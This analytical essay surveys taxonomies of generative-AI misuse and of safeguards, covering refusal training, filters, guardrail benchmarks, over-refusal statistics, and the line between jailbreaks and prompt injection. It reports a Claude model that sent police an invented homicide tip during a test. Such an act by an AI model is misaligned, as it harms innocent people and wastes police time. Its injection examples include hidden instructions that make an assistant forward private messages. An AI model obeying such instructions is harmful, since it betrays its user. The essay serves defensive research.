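The use of AI in influence operations is well documented, but there is usually little evidence of its effect. OpenAI rates each campaign from 1 to 6 by how far it spreads beyond its own accounts, and few get above 2. It gave Dark Clark a 5 and the Iranian articles a 4. Two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) got a 1, and most of their posts drew little or no response. The finding that AI-written text persuades people comes from experiments in which participants have to read it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that real-world manipulation is hard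 to detect, which makes evidence hard to gather.

Concern about biological and chemical weapons rests mostly on anticipated harm. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* explains that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that anyone has built such a weapon with a chatbot's help. Anthropic's cases show that developers do see activity they classify as biological misuse, but trying to get help is far short of building a weapon. A taxonomy that lists fraud and bioweapons side by side should record which harms have been observed and which are anticipated. Otherwise, readers may take the length of the list as a measure of how much harm is occurring, or dismiss the anticipated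 harms because the observed ones are less severe.

### Does misuse require harmful intent?

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI for actions that may cause harm, together with attacks on AI systems. Their definition does not require an intent to harm, although the word "misuse" suggests one.

They then sort people's goals by intent. Fraud, harassment and cyberattacks are "adversarial", and research on weaknesses is "benevolent". Influencing opinion, making money, reaching an audience, parody and opposing the powerful are "not inherently adversarial". Adding up their counts gives 74 tactics (30%) with adversarial goals, 132 (53%) with goals that are not inherently adversarial, 37 (15%) with benevolent goals and six with unclear goals. A definition of misuse that requires an intention to harm could therefore exclude more than half of the tactics they recorded.

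Defining misuse by adversarial aims would also exclude some very harmful uses. People who sell fake sexual videos of celebrities usually want money, which Marchal and colleagues count as a goal that is not inherently adversarial, but the sellers know that the celebrities never agreed. A better test seems to be whether the person knew, or had good reason to know, that the use would wrong someone. The paper is also inconsistent about which goals are adversarial. A table lists market manipulation as an adversarial goal, but the text discusses it with goals that people may pursue without meaning harm.

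Still, a classification can't ignore intent altogether. In one of the two Chinese campaigns, the operators had ChatGPT write comments claiming that data centres raise ordinary Americans' electricity bills. They posted these next to links to genuine news stories about the power market. An American who sincerely posted the same comment would be doing nothing wrong. The campaign was misuse because the operators posed as Americans and hid whom they worked for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations by deception about who is behind them or what those people want, without reference to whether the content is false.

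**Dual-use requests.** Someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a program may want to repair them or to break in. Inside Privacy notes that it is difficult to restrict the harmful requests without slowing down the people who build defences. These requests should be classified by intent, but the model often can't observe it, and even knowing who is asking may not be enough to determine it. According to Anthropic, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

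A model can sometimes help with one part of such a request and leave out another. A user in the second Chinese campaign asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring public opinion online. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it for surveillance. A classification of misuse should therefore label the use rather than the text of the request, because the same text can serve misuse or maintenance depending on who sends it.

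OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, so the Dark Clark operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A student in Moscow might do the same to get help with chemistry homework, deliberately breaking a rule but harming nobody. The student is a misuser if misuse means breaking the provider's rules, but not if it means causing or helping to cause harm, and the second answer seems right.

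Creators on TikTok used AI-generated voices to make dead or missing children appear to narrate what had happened to them. Marchal and colleagues point out that such uses don't necessarily break a model's content policies, but they see serious ethical problems in using the likeness of people who can't consent. Misuse is therefore not the same as rule-breaking, and a count of banned accounts reflects the rules a company chose to enforce as well as the harm people tried to do.

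**A user may be deceived by someone else.** The research centre behind Dark Clark employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. It described itself as studying the Indian diaspora in the region, and its staff wrote most of its original content. Suppose one of them had used a chatbot to polish an article on trade with India. The employee would have meant no harm and had no reason to expect any, but the operators would have used the article to make their front look credible.

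This case meets the intent requirement only if the intent can belong to anyone involved, not just the person typing. A good record would therefore have one field for who used the model and another for who sought the harm. Records of stolen accounts need the same two fields. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers used a stolen AI access key to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so the legitimate customer was a victim even though their account appeared to belong to an attacker. The user and the person seeking the harm also differ when a third party hides instructions in a document.

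### Agents that cause harm without a misuser

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", Bot Mutiny reports.

If a human prankster had used a chatbot to write the same tip, it would still have risked wasting police time and casting suspicion on an innocent person. The tactic, which Marchal and colleagues would call falsification, would also have been the same. Only sorting by intent separates the two cases, because no person sought the harm in the actual one.

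Existing schemes mostly put such cases outside misuse. Marchal and colleagues exclude harm from malfunctions with no discernible actor. The International AI Safety Report also treats malicious use and malfunction as different ways AI causes harm, according to the summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026* (2026). This leaves open whether harmful actions by agents should count as malfunctions or have their own category.

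One argument for a separate category is that OpenAI and Anthropic respond to misuse by banning accounts and sharing what they learn with the authorities, but in the Philadelphia case there was no misuser for Anthropic to ban or report. The case also differs from an ordinary malfunction. A chatbot's false statement usually does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, while an agent can send the false statement to the police itself. Limits on what an agent may do are therefore relevant in a way they aren't for a chatbot that only answers questions. If these cases were counted as misuse, a rise in the total could mean more criminals or less reliable agents, which call for different policies.

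The main argument against a category defined by the absence of a misuser is that it may suggest nobody is responsible. Somebody built the agent, gave it access to real websites and decided how closely to watch it, and the police complaint was about this kind of human conduct. A person can be careless without being a misuser, and a label such as "autonomous harm" makes that carelessness easy to overlook.

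The boundary is also hard to draw when a criminal delegates most of an attack. Suppose the Russian espionage group's agents, told to break into one ministry, had also broken into a hospital that nobody had mentioned. It still seems better to call this misuse than to treat it like the Philadelphia tip, because the operators had set the agents to do this kind of harm. A harder case is a company that tells an agent to get a task done by any means and doesn't ask how. The company doesn't seek harm, but it has good reason to expect some.

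The distinction hardly matters for some purposes. A filter that blocks false police tips works equally well whether a prankster or an agent invented them, so a paper about such a filter doesn't need to go under either heading.

On balance, the case for separating them is stronger, mainly because of the statistics and the difference in remedies. Recording whether anyone sought the harm and who was in charge of the system in each incident can answer the objection about responsibility. The prankster's tip would be recorded as harm that someone sought, with the prankster in charge, and Claude's tip as harm that no one sought, with Anthropic in charge.

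## Safeguards: sorting by where and how they act

A single safeguard can protect against many kinds of misuse, so the categories for misuse don't work for safeguards. It is more natural to sort safeguards by where they act, from the model's training text to the user's account.

| Where it acts | Example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving hacking manuals out of the training text | Anyone with the weights and the missing material, by further training |
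| Model weights | Refusal training | Anyone with the weights |
| Input | A filter that reads requests | Whoever runs the model |
| Internal activations | A detector that reads the model's calculations as it generates an answer | Whoever runs the model |
| Output | A filter that reads answers | Whoever runs the model |
| User account | Banning a customer who keeps asking for malware | The company that offers the service |

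Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. They change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next.

Many surveys list fewer places where a safeguard can act. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides defences into those that act on the prompt, those that evaluate the output and those that change the model. It describes Yi and colleagues as using only a prompt level and a model level. A short list is easier to apply, but it merges safeguards that fail in different ways. For example, if a developer leaves hacking manuals out of the training text, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, but if the developer includes them and trains the model to refuse, the attacker only has to get past the refusal.

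Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried the first approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it introduced in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept its general coding skills. Those skills are also useful for hacking, which limits what the removal can achieve.

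### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually starts with people writing good answers to a large set of harmless and harmful requests. The good answer to a harmful request is a refusal, perhaps with an offer of safer help. The developer then trains the model to predict these answers piece by piece, as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. After this step, a refusal is the most likely continuation of a request for a phishing email.

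The next step collects preferences. The model generates two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r. The usual method fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Under the formula, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either of two answers with equal scores. If a refusal scores 2 points more than a compliant answer, the rater has an 88% chance of choosing the refusal.

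The developer then uses these scores for reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, so the algorithm maximises the average of

r − β × log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model tends to drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

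In 2022 Anthropic introduced a variant, Constitutional AI, that replaces most human judgements about harm with a list of written principles. The model answers harmful requests, then generates a criticism of each answer based on one of the principles, and then a corrected answer, which the developer uses to train it. In the preference step, a model replaces the human raters and uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers. This makes the rules easier to read and change, but any mistakes the model makes in applying them go into the training.

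Raters and principles also determine how cautious the model becomes. If raters prefer a refusal whenever they are unsure, the reward model will give high scores to refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious.

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they keep generating new attacks on the model and add them to the training examples. Hong and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each of these examples, but that making a model larger does not consistently make it harder to attack.

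### How a content filter works

A content filter gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the user sees a standard refusal instead of the model's answer. A filter on requests can block a request before the model starts to answer, while a filter on answers may stop one halfway.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service gets 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the others. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

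| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful share of everything stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Same filter, higher threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Better filter: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

Raising the threshold lets through about 9,000 more harmless requests, but also another 15 harmful ones. Only a better filter would reduce both kinds of error. Raising the threshold is probably worthwhile when the harm is spam, but it may not be when the harm is help with a biological weapon.

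Using two filters in a row can improve filtering without much computation. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, which monitors every exchange. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier built from a small Claude model. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, because the second stage can still let the exchange through. The extra computation was 3.5% of what the previous generation of filters had needed.

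### Filters in commercial use

Cunningham and colleagues' red teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across many harmful requests. None of the jailbreaks they found could get the final system to answer all eight test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. They found about 0.5 serious weaknesses per 100,000 queries, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's earlier filters.

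Newer results concern filters on more capable models. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had withdrawn because of US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that led to those controls "in over 99% of cases". This is a good result against a known technique, but it doesn't show how the classifier handles techniques its designers had not seen.

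*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, uses a broader test. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and the costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Cost is in some ways a better measure than attack success rate, because repeated attempts make an attack more expensive rather than making it look more successful. But it measures all of a model's safeguards together, so it can't show how much the filters contributed.

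A filter also protects only the traffic it screens. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months in which the company's bioweapon classifiers did not cover exchanges with its contractors. A taxonomy of mechanisms puts a filter in the same category whether it is on or off, so anyone using such a taxonomy to assess a company's protection also needs to record which traffic each safeguard covers.

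### Six dimensions for guardrails

*Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) classifies 45 guardrails on six dimensions. It leaves out refusal training because it defines guardrails as safeguards that don't alter the model's weights.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Stage of intervention | Before the model processes the request; during generation; after the answer |
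| Technique | Fixed rules; a classifier or statistical test; another language model |
| Unit examined | Single words or word fragments; a whole request or answer; a whole conversation |
| Reactiveness | Static (examines the input as it is); dynamic (alters the input to disrupt an attack) |
| Applicability | Works with black-box access; needs white-box access |
| Explainability | Gives understandable reasons for its decisions; does not |

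The scheme is useful because its dimensions help predict how much time and memory a safeguard needs. When Wang and colleagues ran the same detector on requests and on answers, checking answers always took longer, because the detector had to wait for the model to finish. Checking requests sometimes saved time, since a blocked request needs no answer. Guardrails that use another language model generally needed more memory than rule-based ones, though one gradient-based detector needed more than several of those that use a language model.

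The dimensions are not independent. Taking one value from each gives 216 possible combinations, but most probably describe no existing guardrail. Nearly all guardrails that act during generation use a classifier or statistical test, and they typically need white-box access. Many guardrails also have more than one value on a dimension. Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, can check requests, answers or both, and Wang and colleagues test the two versions separately, which is sensible because they perform differently.

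Wang and colleagues define the "whole conversation" category as covering the entire conversation history, but in their analysis they apply it to guardrails that read an answer together with the request. These guardrails may not see earlier turns, so readers can't rely on the label to find protection against attacks that unfold over several messages.

### Detection and mitigation

Hong and colleagues sort defences first by goal. Detection flags a suspicious input, output or internal state, and mitigation intervenes to neutralise the danger.

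| Goal | Where | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Input | Analysing the text of the prompt; inferring the intent behind it |
| Detection | Output | Classifying the meaning of the answer; analysing probabilities over answers |
| Detection | Internal state | Reading activations; analysing gradients |
| Mitigation | Input | Rewriting the prompt; adding safety instructions |
| Mitigation | Training | Fine-tuning on safety data; adversarial training |
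| Mitigation | Model | Editing or steering its internals; having it revise its answer |
| Mitigation | Output | Filtering answers; having the model evaluate its own answer |

A gradient shows how each weight would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Some detectors use it because harmful requests tend to produce a recognisable pattern in it.

This scheme covers refusal training, which Wang and colleagues leave out. But its first division works badly for content filters, the most common safeguard, because a filter detects harmful text and then blocks it, which puts it under both goals. Hong and colleagues allow several labels for this reason, and they put "output detection/filtering" in one group when they compare results. The division makes more sense for a detector that only alerts a human reviewer, or for refusal training, which needs no separate detector.

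The two schemes also differ on where some defences act. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each, and bases its decision on a vote among the answers. Wang and colleagues discuss it with the guardrails that act after the model answers, while Hong and colleagues group it with those that transform the input. Both are right, because SmoothLLM changes the input in order to compare the outputs.

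Circuit breaking, in which the developer trains the model so that activations associated with harmful answers no longer lead to useful output, is harder to classify. Hong and colleagues list it as a direct modification of the model. Wang and colleagues list it as a guardrail that acts during generation, even though it changes the weights and their definition of guardrails excludes methods that do. The disagreement disappears if the taxonomy has separate fields for what the developer changes and when the safeguard takes effect. Circuit breaking would then be listed as changing the weights and acting on activations during generation.

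### What happened when researchers tested nine defences

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, on Meta's Llama-3-8B. They used nine attacks and counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4o judge gave the answer the highest of five harm scores. Without a guardrail, the average success rate was 23.7%. The best guardrail, a version of GuardReasoner that reasons about each request before deciding, reduced it to 13.5%. The rate rose to 30.3% with SmoothLLM.

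Each average depends heavily on a single attack. One multi-turn attack succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner. Without that attack, GuardReasoner reduced the average success rate from about 15% to under 4%. SmoothLLM's poor average comes from another multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. On the remaining eight attacks, the average was slightly lower with SmoothLLM (23.0%) than with no guardrail (23.8%). Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM works mainly against attacks that add a meaningless string to the request. That would explain why it helps so little against other attacks, but not why it made one of them almost four times as successful.

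The experiment also shows that an attacker has to defeat both the filter and the model's refusal training. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, let through 59.7% of attacks on average, but only 16.3% succeeded, mostly because the model behind it still refused or gave a less harmful answer. The same filter would be much less effective at protecting a model without refusal training.

Wang and colleagues combined security, delay, memory use and false alarms into one score. Prompt Guard ranked first. The version of GuardReasoner with the lowest attack success rate ranked last because it was slow, needed a lot of memory and flagged more harmless requests. The ranking gives equal weight to five measures, only two of which concern security, and a bank would weight them differently from a hobbyist.

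Hong and colleagues tested nine defences against single-turn attacks, using 100 harmful requests. They report results on six commercially hosted models for the five defences that need only black-box access, and on five open-weight models for the four that need white-box access. They also measured how each defence affected harmless tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, without and with it | Multiple-choice accuracy | Instruction following | Safe answers made harmful |
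|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks answers containing listed phrases | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 | −71.5 | 1.0% |
| Back-translation | Reconstructs the request from the answer | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | −51.9 | 1.1% |
| Input filter | Screens requests and removes listed words | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 | −86.1 | 2.7% |
| JailGuard | Compares answers to altered copies of the request | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | −30.8 | 4.1% |
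| SmoothLLM | Takes a vote over altered copies | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | −5.9 | 6.7% |
| PrimeGuard | Routes requests by intent and risk | 37.9% → 6.9% | −4.0 | −11.7 | 2.4% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable answers | 37.7% → 34.9% | −0.8 | +0.4 | 0.7% |
| GradSafe | Screens requests by their gradients | 38.3% → 36.8% | −3.0 | +0.7 | 9.5% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety text to the request | 37.9% → 41.2% | −1.8 | −2.0 | 17.7% |

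The accuracy and instruction-following columns show changes in percentage points. The last column shows a share of all attacked requests in the test.

The output filter has the lowest attack success rate but is almost useless in practice. It reduced the hosted models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to 28.6%, close to chance for questions with four options. Back-translation lowered accuracy even further, presumably because a multiple-choice question can't be reconstructed from the answer "B". These results shouldn't count against content filters in general, because Hong and colleagues designed the two filters as simple baselines that look for refusals and listed words. A trained classifier like Anthropic's works quite differently.

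PrimeGuard offers the best compromise in the table. It removed about four fifths of the successful attacks at a moderate cost in usefulness.

The last column shows how often a defence backfires, which Hong and colleagues define as making an answer harmful when it would have been safe without the defence. A change in the average attack success rate hides this because it shows only the net effect. RPO backfired on 17.7% of attacked requests but raised the overall success rate by only 3.2 points, so it must also have turned harmful answers into safe ones for about 14.5% of requests.

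The size of that net effect also depends on the judge. RPO increased harmful answers by 3.2 points according to the main judge, had no clear effect according to a second judge, and reduced them by 2.0 points according to a check for refusal phrases. The backfire figures come from the main judge, so they are less certain than the table suggests. GradSafe only screens requests, so it should not be able to make a safe answer harmful, but it did so 6.6% of the time on plain harmful requests, without any attack. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because the perplexity filter's figure on those requests was just 0.2%. Something in how the test ran GradSafe may have changed the answers.

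Both studies tested SmoothLLM, GradSafe and a perplexity filter. GradSafe reduced attack success by less than two points in each study. The two perplexity filters work differently, but neither had much effect. SmoothLLM helped in Hong and colleagues' study but did harm in Wang and colleagues', probably because the studies used different attacks. The attack that SmoothLLM made much worse takes several turns, and Hong and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks.

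### Safeguards on open-weight models

A guardrail can constrain users only if they have to go through it. On a hosted service, the filter runs on the company's computers, and every request passes through it before reaching the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the filter, any safety instructions and any detectors that read activations, and the company has no account to ban.

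The remaining safeguards are in the training data and the weights. Users can still remove the refusals, although this sometimes lowers the model's performance, according to CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that released copies cannot receive a patch, so an attack that works on one will keep working. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

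*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack. A model's refusal rate on direct requests is therefore a poor guide to how well its safeguards resist attacks.

The result doesn't settle whether Moonshot's removal of hacking data was worthwhile. A model that lacks some knowledge may comply with a request and still give poor help. Data removal is attractive for open-weight models mainly because defeating a model's refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge. An attacker with enough hacking material and computing power could train that knowledge back in, but this takes much more effort than leaving out a filter.

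A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can put its own filters in front of it. Whether such filters apply depends on who runs the copy, so it would be wrong to classify open-weight models as a category without guardrails.

### Unlearning, watermarks, red teaming and monitoring

If a safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from being misused, several common practices are hard to place.

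**Unlearning** is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Hong and colleagues group it with training on refusal examples, under fine-tuning, because both change the weights. But its purpose is closer to that of leaving material out of the training data. Both try to make the model unable to answer a harmful request well, whereas refusal training makes a harmful answer less likely. This difference deserves its own field in a classification, especially for open-weight models, where refusals are easy to remove. The field should record what a method aims to do, because unlearning can fail and leave the knowledge hidden in the model.

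Watermarking is a safeguard only in a weak sense. It helps a social network or a newspaper recognise a fake news article after a model has written it, which may limit the harm or discourage the attempt. The pattern enters the text during generation but has no effect until somebody checks for it, usually outside the developer's control. None of the six places in the first table covers this, so watermarking needs a seventh, after the output has left the service. Users of an open-weight model can leave out a watermark that depends on the software around the model, just as they can leave out a filter.

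Red teaming does not act at any point in the system, which supports the earlier conclusion that it belongs under evaluation. If it leads to retraining or a new filter, the record of that safeguard can include the red teaming.

Account monitoring often stops misuse only after the first harmful answer, but it can use evidence that a filter on single messages lacks. Suppose a filter catches 95% of a user's harmful requests. If attempts are independent, a user who makes 14 has a roughly even chance of getting at least one past the filter. By then the filter will have blocked about 13 of them, and anyone who reviews the account can see this. Wang and colleagues' scheme has no unit larger than a conversation, so it would need another one for accounts.

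*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method from Anthropic that falls between filtering and monitoring. Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds, judging whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both missed doesn't count against the method. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

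Under Hong and colleagues' scheme, a model's evaluation of its own answer counts as mitigation. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the evaluation happens after the user has received the answer, so it counts as detection. A false-alarm rate of 1% is easier to accept for detection than in the worked example. It still produces about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, but reviewers can start with the most urgent cases, and no harmless user is denied an answer.

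### Over-refusal as a cost

Over-refusal is a drawback of safeguards, and a taxonomy should record it next to each one. Researchers have been able to measure it since 2023, when Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. Llama 2 did badly on these prompts, one of which is about how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a program. Hong and colleagues note that XSTest also includes unsafe prompts for contrast. These are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts alone. Hong and colleagues' input filter removes the word "kill", so it would damage the Python question before it reached the model.

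Current measurements vary widely. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a newer and much larger collection of the same kind, and the worst guardrail flagged 22.1% of them. WildGuard, a filter based on a language model, flagged more than 10% when it read only the request and less than 5% when it also read the answer. A harmless answer is good evidence that a suspicious-looking request was harmless too. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

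Most of the gap between 22.1% and 0.05% probably comes from the prompts. OR-Bench consists of requests that look harmful, while real traffic consists mostly of requests that no reasonable filter would stop. The first figure shows how a guardrail treats borderline cases, and the second shows how often an average user will notice it. A low average can also hide frequent refusals for a few people. If one request in 1,000 concerned laboratory biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that half of them were refused. A useful record of over-refusal therefore has to include the set of prompts and, ideally, the groups of users affected.

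Refusals are also only one way a safeguard can make a model less useful. On the hosted models, back-translation lowered instruction following by 51.9 points but increased refusals on open-ended tasks by only 2.6 points. The models still answered, but often no longer did what the user had asked. JailGuard increased refusals by 26.4 points and lowered instruction following by 30.8 points. In a taxonomy based only on refusals, back-translation would appear much less disruptive than JailGuard, even though it reduced instruction following more.

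## Jailbreaking and prompt injection: where the line runs

Most of the safeguards described so far protect against misuse by the user. But an assistant that reads web pages and emails also takes in text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions.

Several parties can try to instruct a model. Its developer sets safety rules through training. A company that builds an application on the model, such as a customer service chatbot, adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. The user types a request. Third parties have no right to instruct the model, but their words can reach it through documents, emails and web pages.

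In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the safety rules. In direct prompt injection, the user overrides the application's instructions, for example by getting a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read.

| | Jailbreak | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the hostile text | The user | The user | A third party |
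| Whose instructions it overrides | The model developer's | The application developer's | The user's, and often the application developer's |
| Who usually suffers | Someone outside the conversation, or nobody | The application developer | The user |
| The user's role | Misuser, if they seek harm | Misuser, if they seek harm | Victim |

A fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot to write phishing emails is a misuser because the emails will harm other people. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant forward private messages to a stranger, the user may only have asked for a summary of their inbox. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on attacks that make models write insecure code, similarly contrasts jailbreaks, where the end user is the jailbreaker and the victim is often unclear, with the attack it studies, where a third party sets out to harm the end user.

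### How the terms became confused

The security researcher Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website runs them as part of its own query. According to *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), the term first appeared in blog posts in 2022, and bloggers soon used "jailbreak" for the same thing.

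Academic definitions didn't fully separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. Mozes and colleagues, who list both as vulnerabilities, define prompt injection as extracting or manipulating the system prompt, and jailbreaking as writing prompts that produce undesirable behaviour. A user who overrides a safety instruction in the system prompt does both. They also discuss indirect injection as a form of prompt injection, but it fits their definition poorly because a hidden instruction can override the user's request without extracting or manipulating the system prompt.

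Later surveys tried other ways to tell jailbreaks from prompt injections. Chen and colleagues say a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, while an injection disguises user input as a system instruction. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) separates the two by whether the attack changes the original prompt. But it also lists obfuscation as a type of prompt injection, describing it as a way to evade detection and bypass security measures. Most other authors would call that a jailbreak technique.

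Some schemes classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models* (2024) puts jailbreaks under methods based on prompt injection. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used security references do the same. These are the 2025 list of top risks from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats jailbreaks as a form of "prompt manipulation", a broader term that avoids the question of whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection.

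Schulhoff (2024), who had led a study of a global prompt-hacking competition, admitted in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* to having always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X. A month later, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under Willison's test, which another blogger reposted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if it combines trusted text from an application's developer with untrusted text.

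The test rules out some cases but doesn't settle the rest. Commercial chatbots generally have a system prompt, so most jailbreaks of them also combine trusted and untrusted text. Classifying these attacks also requires asking whether they override the application's instructions, the model's safety training or both. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still describes jailbreaking and prompt injection as "often conflated", and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) finds that people frequently use the terms interchangeably.

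### One weakness or two?

The best argument for merging the categories is that both attacks may exploit the same weakness. A model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any web page as a single stream of text, with labels marking the source of each part. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that models often give a system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties, and that this is one of the main weaknesses behind both injections and jailbreaks. The OpenAI team trained a model to ignore lower-ranking instructions that conflict with higher-ranking ones. This made it much more robust, even against types of attack not included in the training.

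In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for the weakness. They trained classifiers to identify, from a model's activations, which source the model attributes a passage to. The training examples put identical text under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. When a passage's style and label didn't match, the activations mostly reflected the style, so text that sounded like a user's was treated as a user's even when it was labeled as outside data. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Imitating a trusted source also worked in ordinary chats, on models that had resisted standard jailbreaks.

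This is good evidence of a shared weakness, but Ye and colleagues limit their claim to jailbreaks that impersonate a higher-ranking source. Other jailbreaks could work even on a model that ranks every instruction correctly, for example if it fails to recognise a harmful request in an unusual encoding.

A prompt injection can request something the assistant should do if its user asks. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an assistant to send next week's calendar to an outside address. A filter that looks for harmful topics would let the instruction through, because the only problem is that someone other than the user wrote it.

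*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes this difference in terms of authorisation. In a jailbreak or direct injection, an authorised user asks for something that isn't allowed, but in an indirect injection the instruction comes from a source with no authority. Defences against indirect injection can therefore track where text came from. One of them, CaMeL, uses the user's request to work out what the agent should do and prevents untrusted data from changing it. CaMeL assumes that the request can be trusted, as *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, but in a jailbreak the request is the attack.

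The two attacks also call for different responses. A provider can ban a jailbreaker, but after an indirect injection it should warn the user and find the page or email that contained the injection. A provider that logged both as "prompt attacks" might ban the victims of injections. Buyers of security products face a similar problem. Pillar Security notes that some vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks they mean.

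It therefore makes sense to study jailbreaking and prompt injection together when training models to rank instructions, but to separate them in incident reports, product descriptions and misuse statistics.

### Sorting prompt attacks by target and damage

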